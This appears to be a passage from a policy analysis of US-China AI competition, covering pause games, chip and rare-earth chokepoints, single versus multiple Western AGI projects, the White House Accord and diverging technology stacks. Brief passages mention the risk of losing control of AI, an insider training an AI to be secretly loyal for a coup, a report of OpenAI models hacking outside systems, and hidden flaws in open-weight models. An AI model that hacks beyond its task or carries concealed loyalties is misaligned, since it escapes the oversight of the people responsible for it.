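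Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the same choice but let the gap between the two countries vary. Each country either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The most important quantity is C, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely. Their formulas give the following outcomes for a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a fairly small part:

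| Outcome | Even race | Leader has an 88% chance if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A wider gap can make a pause easier or harder to achieve, depending on C. If C is 5, two equal rivals need to trust each other to pause, while a clear leader would pause anyway and the follower would then pause too. If C is 2, equal rivals could still agree to pause, but a follower that is well behind would use the leader's pause to catch up.

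The model assumes both countries agree on C, and they may not. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, safety summits and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence is stronger on public unease than on what either government would give up for a pause. The model also has only one round and leaves out what a country earns from each improvement along the way.

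Those earnings weaken the case for restraint more than anything in the equations does. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make a ban easier to verify. But in December 2026 the leading developers are companies that sell their models to millions of customers and use the proceeds to build better ones, so a pause would have to separate banned work from permitted work within the same business.

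Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want exactly the abilities it would ban and that a treaty without verification would have no force. But their own proposal, which relies on the threat of sabotage, needs much of the same information as verification, since a state can't sabotage a secret project it hasn't found. Treaty inspections and the threat of sabotage could support each other, with inspections reducing the risk of an attack based on a false alarm.

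A follower may also want something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it, as countries without nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear power. Applied to AI, the United States might offer China medical or energy research, or chips for civilian use. Offering chips would conflict with current export controls, and the United States would have to be sure they stayed in civilian use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that success also requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because a state has much less reason to take risks to get ahead if it expects to survive being behind.

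## What restrains the leading bloc and its developers

American chip controls restrict China, so they cannot by themselves stop an American developer from becoming dominant. Other possible restraints include the foreign suppliers the developer depends on, its American competitors and outside inspection.

### Suppliers that could refuse to sell

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponized interdependence", the use of shared economic networks to coerce other states. Many of these networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. American investigators searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian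 banks under American and European pressure.

A government that hosts a chokepoint in chipmaking can use it to cut off another country only if its laws reach the right goods and its officials can enforce them. America's allies host several chokepoints, but their goods rarely go straight to the United States. Korean memory goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with Nvidia's processors. Most EUV machines, and most of the Japanese photoresist for advanced chips, also go to factories in Asia. If the Netherlands banned exports of EUV machines to the United States, Intel would suffer, but Nvidia would still get most of its chips from Taiwan. To stop those chips, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC too, or copy America's foreign direct product rule and claim authority over chips made with Dutch machines.

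The estimates below assume that a supplier cuts off everyone who makes chips for American developers. They are rough judgements.

| Supplier | When American developers would feel it | Cost to the supplier's country |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Within months, as stocks of finished chips ran out | Most of TSMC's revenue, and perhaps American military support |
| SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Within months, because memory is already scarce | Sales to Nvidia, and strain on a military alliance |
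| Photoresist makers (Japan) | Within about a year, because photoresist spoils in storage | Lost sales, and customers who look for other suppliers |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Years after it stopped selling machines, months after it stopped servicing them | ASML's largest customers, and American parts |
| Rare earth refiners (China) | Weeks for magnets, longer for chips | Little revenue, but American retaliation and new mines elsewhere |

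Taiwan could do the most damage but has the least reason to, because North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter China. Even a complete halt in Taiwan's chip supply would only slow American developers. In the earlier worked example, a developer relying only on better algorithms would take two years to make the progress it normally makes in one, and probably longer, because research also needs chips.

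ASML also depends on the United States. It makes key parts of its EUV light source in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production. Refusing to sell also leads customers to buy elsewhere. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for photoresist and two other materials bound for South Korea. Korean chip factories kept running, and Korean companies found new suppliers for some of the materials.

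Allies could get more from these chokepoints by bargaining. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best AI models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guaranteed access. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have something valuable to offer in return, and could also ask for the right to inspect the largest AI projects. They would have to ask before a developer gained a decisive advantage, which is hard to time if the developer keeps its best models secret.

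### China's counter-controls

China has more reason than any ally to refuse, and has been building the legal tools to do so. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of the supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets need. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the October rules also covered, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. China copied this method from the United States, which also restricts foreign goods made with inputs it controls. Under the October rules, exports used to make advanced chips would be reviewed case by case.

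China soon suspended the October rules for a year, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing stayed in force. As part of the 2025 truce, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. This is the clearest case of China's chokepoints restraining the United States, but they restrained an American export control, and there is no public sign that they have slowed an American AI developer.

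The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips tested how ready China was to use these controls. On 17 November, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

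A week later the same ministry made a concession. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would stay suspended until 27 January 2027. Only the ban on sales to the American military remained in force. No countermeasure against the chip rule was publicly known by early December.

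China can act quickly. In August, its tighter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States took effect on the day it announced them, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Its caution in November was therefore probably a choice. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days. Both of China's suspensions now expire in January, close to the 19 January deadline for comments on the American rule, so Beijing can offer another extension in return for a softer rule.

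A full Chinese ban on rare earth exports would hurt some American industries almost immediately. After China imposed controls in April 2025, a shortage of magnets stopped production at some car factories within about two months. Chipmakers need smaller quantities and can stockpile more easily. A long ban would also weaken China's position, because it would make mines and refineries elsewhere profitable.

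### One American project or several

The leading American developers rely on much the same suppliers, so a foreign government can't easily restrain just one of them. A developer's competitors can restrain it by hiring its staff, matching its models and exposing its failures. That check would disappear if the US government merged the developers into one project. Secrecy and the race with China make such a merger more tempting.

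Security is expensive, and each developer has to pay for its own. If protecting model weights against a determined foreign state cost $5 billion a year, five developers would pay $25 billion in total, while a single project would pay $5 billion. Pooling chips would also lengthen the lead. Suppose five equal American companies together have ten times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. In the earlier worked example, merging the five adds almost nine months to the American lead, whereas the chip bans appear to have added about two. If China's chips were also divided among three companies, and China merged those companies in response, the American gain would shrink to less than three months.

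Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined such a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024; AGI means artificial general intelligence). They expect it to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also has benefits, such as giving companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems.

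They find it harder to predict how a single project would affect the race with China. A longer lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American model weights or blockade Taiwan. A large government project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created it to beat China would find pausing politically hard. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would probably have fewer systems to defend and more government protection, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

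Their main worry is the concentration of power. If the project had no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI, which would leave everyone else relatively weaker, and it would be more closely tied to the government. Someone inside could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person or group, and then use it in a coup. A charter could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but its leaders could abandon those rules once they were powerful enough. Competition is harder to abandon because a company can't simply decide to have no competitors.

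Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think how well the arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

China's shortage of chips is a serious objection to Forethought's argument, which assumes that China would speed up in response to a merger. Forethought concedes in the note that China might lack the computing power to do so. The more effective the chip controls are, the less China can respond and the more attractive a merger looks to the US government.

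The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of such a catastrophe below 10%. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth, because developers no longer raced each other, but raised the chance of a coup by three percentage points. At a 10% risk of losing control, the merger would remove two points of risk and add three. At 30%, it would remove six and add three. Someone who worries much more about losing control of AI than about its owners seizing power could therefore reasonably favour a single project.

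Others think a merger is inevitable because training costs keep rising. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two developers. To stop one developer from pulling away, the government could make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If effective computing power grew ninefold a year, as in the worked example, those models would be about 13 months behind. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would shrink to about six months, so the rule would shorten the permitted lead just as each month of lead became more valuable. But every buyer would be another target for thieves, and a government intent on secrecy would probably resist the idea.

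Competition restrains companies better than it restrains their government, because a government that can veto every developer's releases could become dominant through several companies at once.

### Secrecy and the power of insiders

Competitors can expose only what they know about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the most important period of AI development might pass without outsiders noticing, because a developer would use its AI to automate its research and hide the results for months to protect its lead. Perhaps a few dozen people would know what the newest systems could do. They, their executives and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and nobody else could correct their mistakes. This group would also control AI that could give them power over everyone else.

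Employees who talk to outsiders are one of the few checks on a group planning to seize power, and the check weakens as the group shrinks. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. With 300 people, exposure is almost certain. With 30 the chance is about 45%, and with five it is about 10%. The actual chances would be lower because the leaders would choose people they trusted. The leaders would also need fewer people as AI takes over the research.

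Recent events at OpenAI fit part of this argument. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings, but only after the hacking.

The usual objection to openness is that it helps rivals, because publishing algorithms or weights would shorten a lead as much as having them stolen. Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy for a similar reason, as he feared that openness would intensify the race.

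But the argument against secrecy mainly requires a developer to tell outsiders what its AI can do, what goals it trained the AI to pursue and why it believes the AI is safe. The developer can still keep its methods and weights secret. Even this limited disclosure can show competitors where to look, as OpenAI's o1 did. The developer would probably lose a few months of its lead at most, while a small group that used secrecy to seize power might never have to give it back. Disclosing capabilities is therefore usually worth the lost lead, except in a close race with a hostile rival, where the news could push both sides to cut corners on safety.

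### What the White House Accord checks

The main American attempt at oversight is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes its four layers: a company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, which is valuable because a developer could gain a decisive advantage with a model it never released.

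The accord depends on the companies' goodwill, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The White House has since set deadlines, but according to Stan's list, each company need only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January.

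Each company hires its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the client. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

Its larger gap is that it barely addresses what a company uses its AI for, as opposed to whether the company controls it. A developer whose models never hacked anyone and obeyed every instruction could pass every audit while gaining a decisive advantage. None of the four layers limits how far a developer may pull ahead or requires it to tell the public what its unreleased models can do.

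The accord doesn't restrain the government either. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. He may be well placed to learn about hidden capabilities, but he reports to the president. If the president and a developer sought dominance together, only courts, Congress or insiders could stop them.

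### A project shared between governments

A multilateral project would put the most advanced AI under several governments. The satellite organisation Intelsat is a partial precedent. When it began in 1964, the United States provided most of the money and technology and held about 61% of the votes, but later agreements reduced its share. An AI project could give votes to the countries that supply the machines, chips and memory. If major decisions needed 70% of the votes and the United States had 60%, it could block any of them but would need allies to pass one.

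Votes would matter only as long as members obeyed them. If the data centres were in Texas, the American government could seize them and keep the model weights. Spreading the hardware across several countries would make this harder, but it would also slow training and give spies more sites to attack. Allies could threaten to withhold memory chips or stop servicing chipmaking machines, but the United States might already have the AI it needed by the time those measures took effect.

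Deciding whether to include China is just as difficult. Beijing would see a project that excluded it as the American bloc's attempt at dominance, and might respond with the sabotage or war that a secret national project could provoke. Including China would require sharing enough for Chinese officials to trust the project. The United States would then give up much of the lead its export controls are meant to protect, and it has little reason to agree to that while it expects to win alone.

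A multilateral project would also concentrate power if it replaced all its members' private developers. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to training base models and testing their safety, then giving several companies access to models close to the best so that they can adapt and sell them. If governments ran such a project jointly, these companies could still notice if it misused its position. But the central project would keep its strongest model to itself, so its members would still need inspectors inside it.

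## How separate technology stacks form

If a government has no vote in a joint AI project and has good reason to fear that foreigners will cut off its access to chips or models, it can try to build its own. China has been doing this for years. As of late 2026, the American and Chinese technology stacks are largely separate in some layers and barely separate in others.

| Layer | How separate in late 2026 | What still connects the two sides |
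|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Far apart for the most advanced chips, less so for older ones | Dutch and Japanese machines that Chinese factories already own |
| Chips | Separate designs, but Chinese companies use both | Legal, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and foreign parts in Huawei's |
| Programming software | Separate close to the chip | Open-source programs that run on both |
| Data centres | Separating quickly since November 2026 | Foreign data centres with Chinese tenants |
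| Models | Separate in China, much less so elsewhere | Chinese open-weight models running on American chips |
| Standards | Separate laws, largely shared technical interfaces | Common ways of sending requests to a model |

### From a refused sale to a substitute

When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, or fear they soon won't be able to, they order Chinese chips even if these are worse. Chinese designers can then count on sales at home, so they invest in new designs and production. They learn from making the chips and from customers' complaints. As the chips improve, buyers need Nvidia's less.

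The early steps are visible in Chinese companies' 2027 budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.4 billion, on Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that, since the November rule on remote access, Tencent has considered moving up to half of that budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its chip unit, and ByteDance on its own designs. None of them has settled the amounts, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

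Guaranteed demand doesn't help Chinese chipmakers much if the factories are full. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst who says the foundry SMIC is working at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards much older manufacturing processes. The November rule therefore both increased demand for Chinese chips and reduced the supply of some of them. AsiaOne's sources say total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will probably slow.

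Learning by doing also takes a lot of production. In many industries, unit costs fall by very roughly 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If a Chinese chip's computing power cost twice as much as Nvidia's, its maker would need about three doublings to match Nvidia's present cost. But Nvidia's costs would be falling too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes that the cost of computing power falls by 25% a year. At that rate, the Chinese maker's cumulative output would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year just to keep the gap from widening. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory make that growth much harder.

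China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, so the controls did not start this process. But they gave private companies a commercial reason to use Chinese suppliers, as Beijing already wanted, because a company that could lose its American supplier has more to gain from a Chinese one.

### Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia

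Beijing also creates demand for Chinese products by restricting foreign ones. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A month later it reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new factories had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies make many etching and deposition machines but no replacement for ASML's best lithography machines, so a factory can meet the quota and still depend on foreign tools for its hardest steps.

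The policy was harder to maintain for Nvidia's H200, because Chinese developers badly wanted it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by early November, while far more sat in Hong Kong without Beijing's import approval. Officials had reportedly told developers they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running finished models.

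That division makes sense as industrial policy. Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace in training, while running models for millions of users gives Huawei and its competitors the large, steady orders they need. But it also makes training hardware more expensive. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

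The American and Chinese governments are largely responsible for the separation of chips, and many Chinese customers would reverse it if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 at 55%. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, so Beijing has had fewer Nvidia chips to refuse since then.

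### What CUDA and CANN do

A chip needs software to make use of it. Nvidia released its software, CUDA, in 2007 so that programmers could use graphics chips for general calculation. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, an open-source programming framework, and never write CUDA code. They describe a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the thousands of processing units on a chip. CUDA provides libraries of fast kernels, tools for writing new ones, and software that moves data between chips.

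A kernel written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's, which have a different internal design. Huawei therefore built CANN, which includes a kernel library, a compiler that prepares sequences of operations for the chip, and software for communication between chips. An adapter connects PyTorch to CANN, so in principle a developer can keep the same PyTorch model and change only the software and chips it runs on.

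The new software has gaps. If CANN has no fast kernel for an operation, a model that uses it may run slowly or crash. Nvidia users rarely have this problem, because thousands of other developers have already used almost every common combination of features and reported what went wrong. That accumulated experience locks developers in to Nvidia even when another chip has good specifications.

### What porting a model costs

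*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two applications to a machine with 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. One used a DeepSeek model of about 300 gigabytes to grade other models' answers. The other used a 540-gigabyte model that handles text and images. Both needed vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and a plug-in that adapts it to Huawei's chips.

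Getting both applications to work took twelve changes to the plug-in's source code. The worst errors made the model's output wrong without stopping it from running. For example, Yu had to divide the larger model's layers between two groups of chips, and at the boundary the software merged several parallel streams of data into one and then copied the result back into each. Yu found such errors by comparing each layer's results with those of a trusted version.

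Yu also switched off several features that would have made the models faster, because they caused crashes or wrong results. Under sustained load the chips sometimes failed with error codes that were little help in finding the cause, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time, and its total output fell with six.

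The port did succeed. The image model scored 57.8% on a test of university-level questions about images, in line with the original software. Yu concludes that engineering, rather than hardware, accounts for most of the cost of such a move. The evidence comes from one machine and two unusually demanding models, and does not include a speed comparison with Nvidia chips. Later versions of the plug-in may fix many of the faults.

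Porting costs matter much less to a large company than to a small one. Suppose ten engineers at $300,000 a year can keep a developer's models working on Huawei chips. Their pay would equal 30% of chip spending at a start-up that spends $10 million a year on chips, but only 0.1% at a company that spends $3 billion. CUDA therefore helps Nvidia keep small customers more than it helps it keep ByteDance or Alibaba. Huawei can also spread the cost of porting by publishing its software, and in 2025 it announced that it would make CANN open source.

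### AI agents that write chip code

AI coding agents could reduce the cost further, but they start out worse at programming Huawei's Ascend chips. CUDA code is common on the public internet and Ascend code is scarce, so language models' training data contains little of it. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which describes a Huawei coding system, cites tests in which models wrote a correct CUDA kernel on the first attempt 44% to 53% of the time and a correct Ascend kernel at most 2.1% of the time.

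An agent can write a kernel, compile it, compare the output with a correct answer and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one correct kernel 87% of the time. Attempts at hard kernels aren't independent, however, because a model that misunderstands the chip will repeat the same mistake. The newer systems therefore give the model the knowledge it lacks. *AscendCraft* (2026) has the model write each kernel in a simpler language designed for the purpose, then translates it into Ascend code in several steps. *AgenticCANN* (2026) gives agents structured information about the hardware and tests them on 54 operations.

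Many of the kernels from *AscendCraft* ran at least as fast as PyTorch's basic mode on the same chip, but this is a modest standard because the basic mode runs operations one by one without optimising them together. A system can also fail even when its kernels are correct. Yu's silent error, for example, arose between parts of the software that each worked on their own. Agents can look for such errors too, but they need a trusted version to compare with, and for now that version usually runs on Nvidia chips.

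The same agents also improve code for Nvidia, but they should help Huawei more, because its software has more gaps and fewer human programmers to fill them. If they do, CUDA will protect Nvidia's position less, and the remaining obstacle for Chinese developers will be the number and quality of the chips.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Training is harder to move to different chips than running a finished model, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek gave up on training its R2 model with Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei has trained large models on them. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes one with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens of text using 8,192 Ascend chips. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the short-lived US control on model weights.

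*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published a month later, describes a model with 718 billion parameters that uses only a small part of them for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1, then four months old. Zhipu released the image generator GLM-Image in January 2026 and says it trained the model entirely on Ascend chips.

These cases show that Chinese-designed chips can train models near the frontier. The cases are weaker evidence that other developers could easily do the same, because Huawei's engineers could fix CANN themselves whenever it failed. The chips also may not have been entirely Chinese, since many Ascends of that period contained foreign processors and memory.

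Most Chinese developers avoided the problem by renting Nvidia chips abroad, which also let them keep using their CUDA software. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate cited by Kok and colleagues. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Bankers have since paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was meant to serve ByteDance.

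Even before the rule, Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Large Chinese companies can use data centres in China instead. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from their competitors Alibaba or Tencent, so separating data centres could also concentrate China's AI industry in fewer companies.

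### Why models cross the divide

The model layer is less divided because weights are numbers, and the software that runs them works on many kinds of chip. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. Matsuoka calculates that one copy needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of roughly ten H100s. An American company can download the model and run it on Nvidia chips in the United States without dealing with Zhipu.

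Many American companies use Chinese models in this way. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the trend, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

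Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China. The chairmen acknowledge that no American open-weight model offers the same combination of price and performance, and their first recommendation is to build one.

The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

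DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. That supports part of the comparison, but the work would be a software project for one company, not a national programme to replace radio masts. Alibaba also can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, though it could withhold the next version. The more serious worry is that a model might contain hidden flaws or biases that ordinary tests would miss.

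Open weights also spread dangerous abilities. The committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. It is hard for an American developer to turn a lead in hacking into dominance if anyone can download a similar ability within half a year, but this also means that criminals can download it.

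### Did containment make China more open?

If American controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models, the controls helped create the competition that American developers now face. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues look for signs of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project to work on it themselves, in the weeks around four American policy events from August 2022 to December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American group.

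The timing fits the idea that controls push developers towards technology that nobody can take away, but it doesn't establish the cause, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They also had to use the time of each fork to guess where the programmer lived, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes most of Europe's working day and the American morning.

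Other events could explain some of the rise. The baseline for the October 2022 controls was the week before them, which fell during a Chinese national holiday, when programmers probably did less work. DeepSeek released its V3 model within weeks of the December 2024 controls, and the model would have attracted forks anyway. A further comparison with projects unrelated to language models should remove much of the holiday effect, but not the effect of a popular new model.

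Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, but that these models hardly appear in American patents. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to mention the models. Publication delays may be another reason, because patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, and many of the best-known Chinese models are newer than that.

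Shared technical standards make it easier to combine products from both countries. Yu's DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, for example, received requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models. A customer whose software uses that format can often change models by editing a few lines of code. Laws differ much more than technical standards do, and a service that passes China's security assessment may still break European privacy law.

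### What other countries can choose

The US government wants other countries to buy American technology at every layer of the stack. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, with help from federal lenders, to support export packages in which groups of American companies combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. A country that buys such a package gets the best technology available, but it also gives the US government several ways to cut off its access, as customers abroad learned when two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026.

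Models are the strongest part of what China offers other countries. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance promotes cross-border open-source cooperation and shared AI resources, and a foreign government can download a Chinese model without signing an agreement. Huawei and its Chinese competitors can't yet make enough hardware to meet demand at home, so a country that prefers Chinese models will usually run them on American chips.

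Even projects meant to secure national independence mix the two stacks. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea held a contest to develop a sovereign model and in January 2026 dropped the internet company Naver, whose entry used part of a Qwen model. Switzerland's public universities trained their own model, Apertus, from scratch, but its largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2.

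Few countries could afford to go much further. Matsuoka estimates that training one frontier model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. If developers use 2.5 times as much computing power each year and the cost of that power falls by 25% a year, training a model will cost $18 billion by 2030. If a memory shortage limits the fall to 10% a year, training will cost $38 billion. A country with $2 billion to spend could pay for one such model now, but for only 5% to 11% of one in 2030.

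Matsuoka estimates that adapting someone else's open-weight model to match the previous generation of leading models costs nearly $40 million, about a fortieth of the cost of training a frontier model. That could fall to as little as $5 million by 2030. These projections assume that developers keep publishing strong open-weight models.

Running the model would then be the larger expense. A thousand copies of GLM-5.2 would need about 10,000 H100s, which at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, excluding servers, buildings and electricity. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of producing a million tokens on the same hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on demand and how fully operators used the hardware. Several small countries could save money by sharing a data centre and keeping its chips busier, if they could agree on whose requests came first.

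Renting from an American cloud company avoids the cost of building data centres, but the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Matsuoka therefore argues that a country needs data centres it owns and operates, as well as open weights. For now those data centres would probably contain American chips, which in some countries need an American licence.

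## Whether the separation could become permanent

The separation of American and Chinese technology would be permanent if it continued after the controls that caused it ended. A fair test would be to lift every restriction, wait about five years for data centres to replace their chips, and see whether buyers still chose their own country's products. Nobody can run that test, but economic theory and three earlier cases of restricted technology suggest what the result might be.

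### How lock-in works

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how a market can get stuck with an inferior technology. It models buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If chance brings a run of buyers who prefer A, A may gain so many users that even people who would otherwise prefer B choose it, and from then on B gets no new customers.

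If B's own qualities are worth d more to a buyer than A's, and each additional user adds r to a technology's value, the buyer chooses A once A's lead in users exceeds d/r. Suppose Nvidia's chip is worth 10 points more to a Chinese company than Huawei's, before counting the programmers who know each chip's software, and every 100,000 such programmers in China add one point. Companies then choose Huawei once its lead exceeds one million programmers. If the export controls end when 1.2 million programmers know Huawei's software and 400,000 know Nvidia's, Huawei's lead is only 800,000 and companies go back to Nvidia. If the controls end when 1.5 million know Huawei's and 300,000 know Nvidia's, the lead is 1.2 million, so companies stay with Huawei and its lead keeps growing.

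Arthur found that such outcomes are hard to predict and hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Buyers' expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people adopt the technology they expect to win. But in the basic model one technology takes the whole market, so two stacks can both last only if something keeps their users apart. The article *Path Dependence*, from an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. Two countries with few connecting lines can therefore keep different gauges for a long time.

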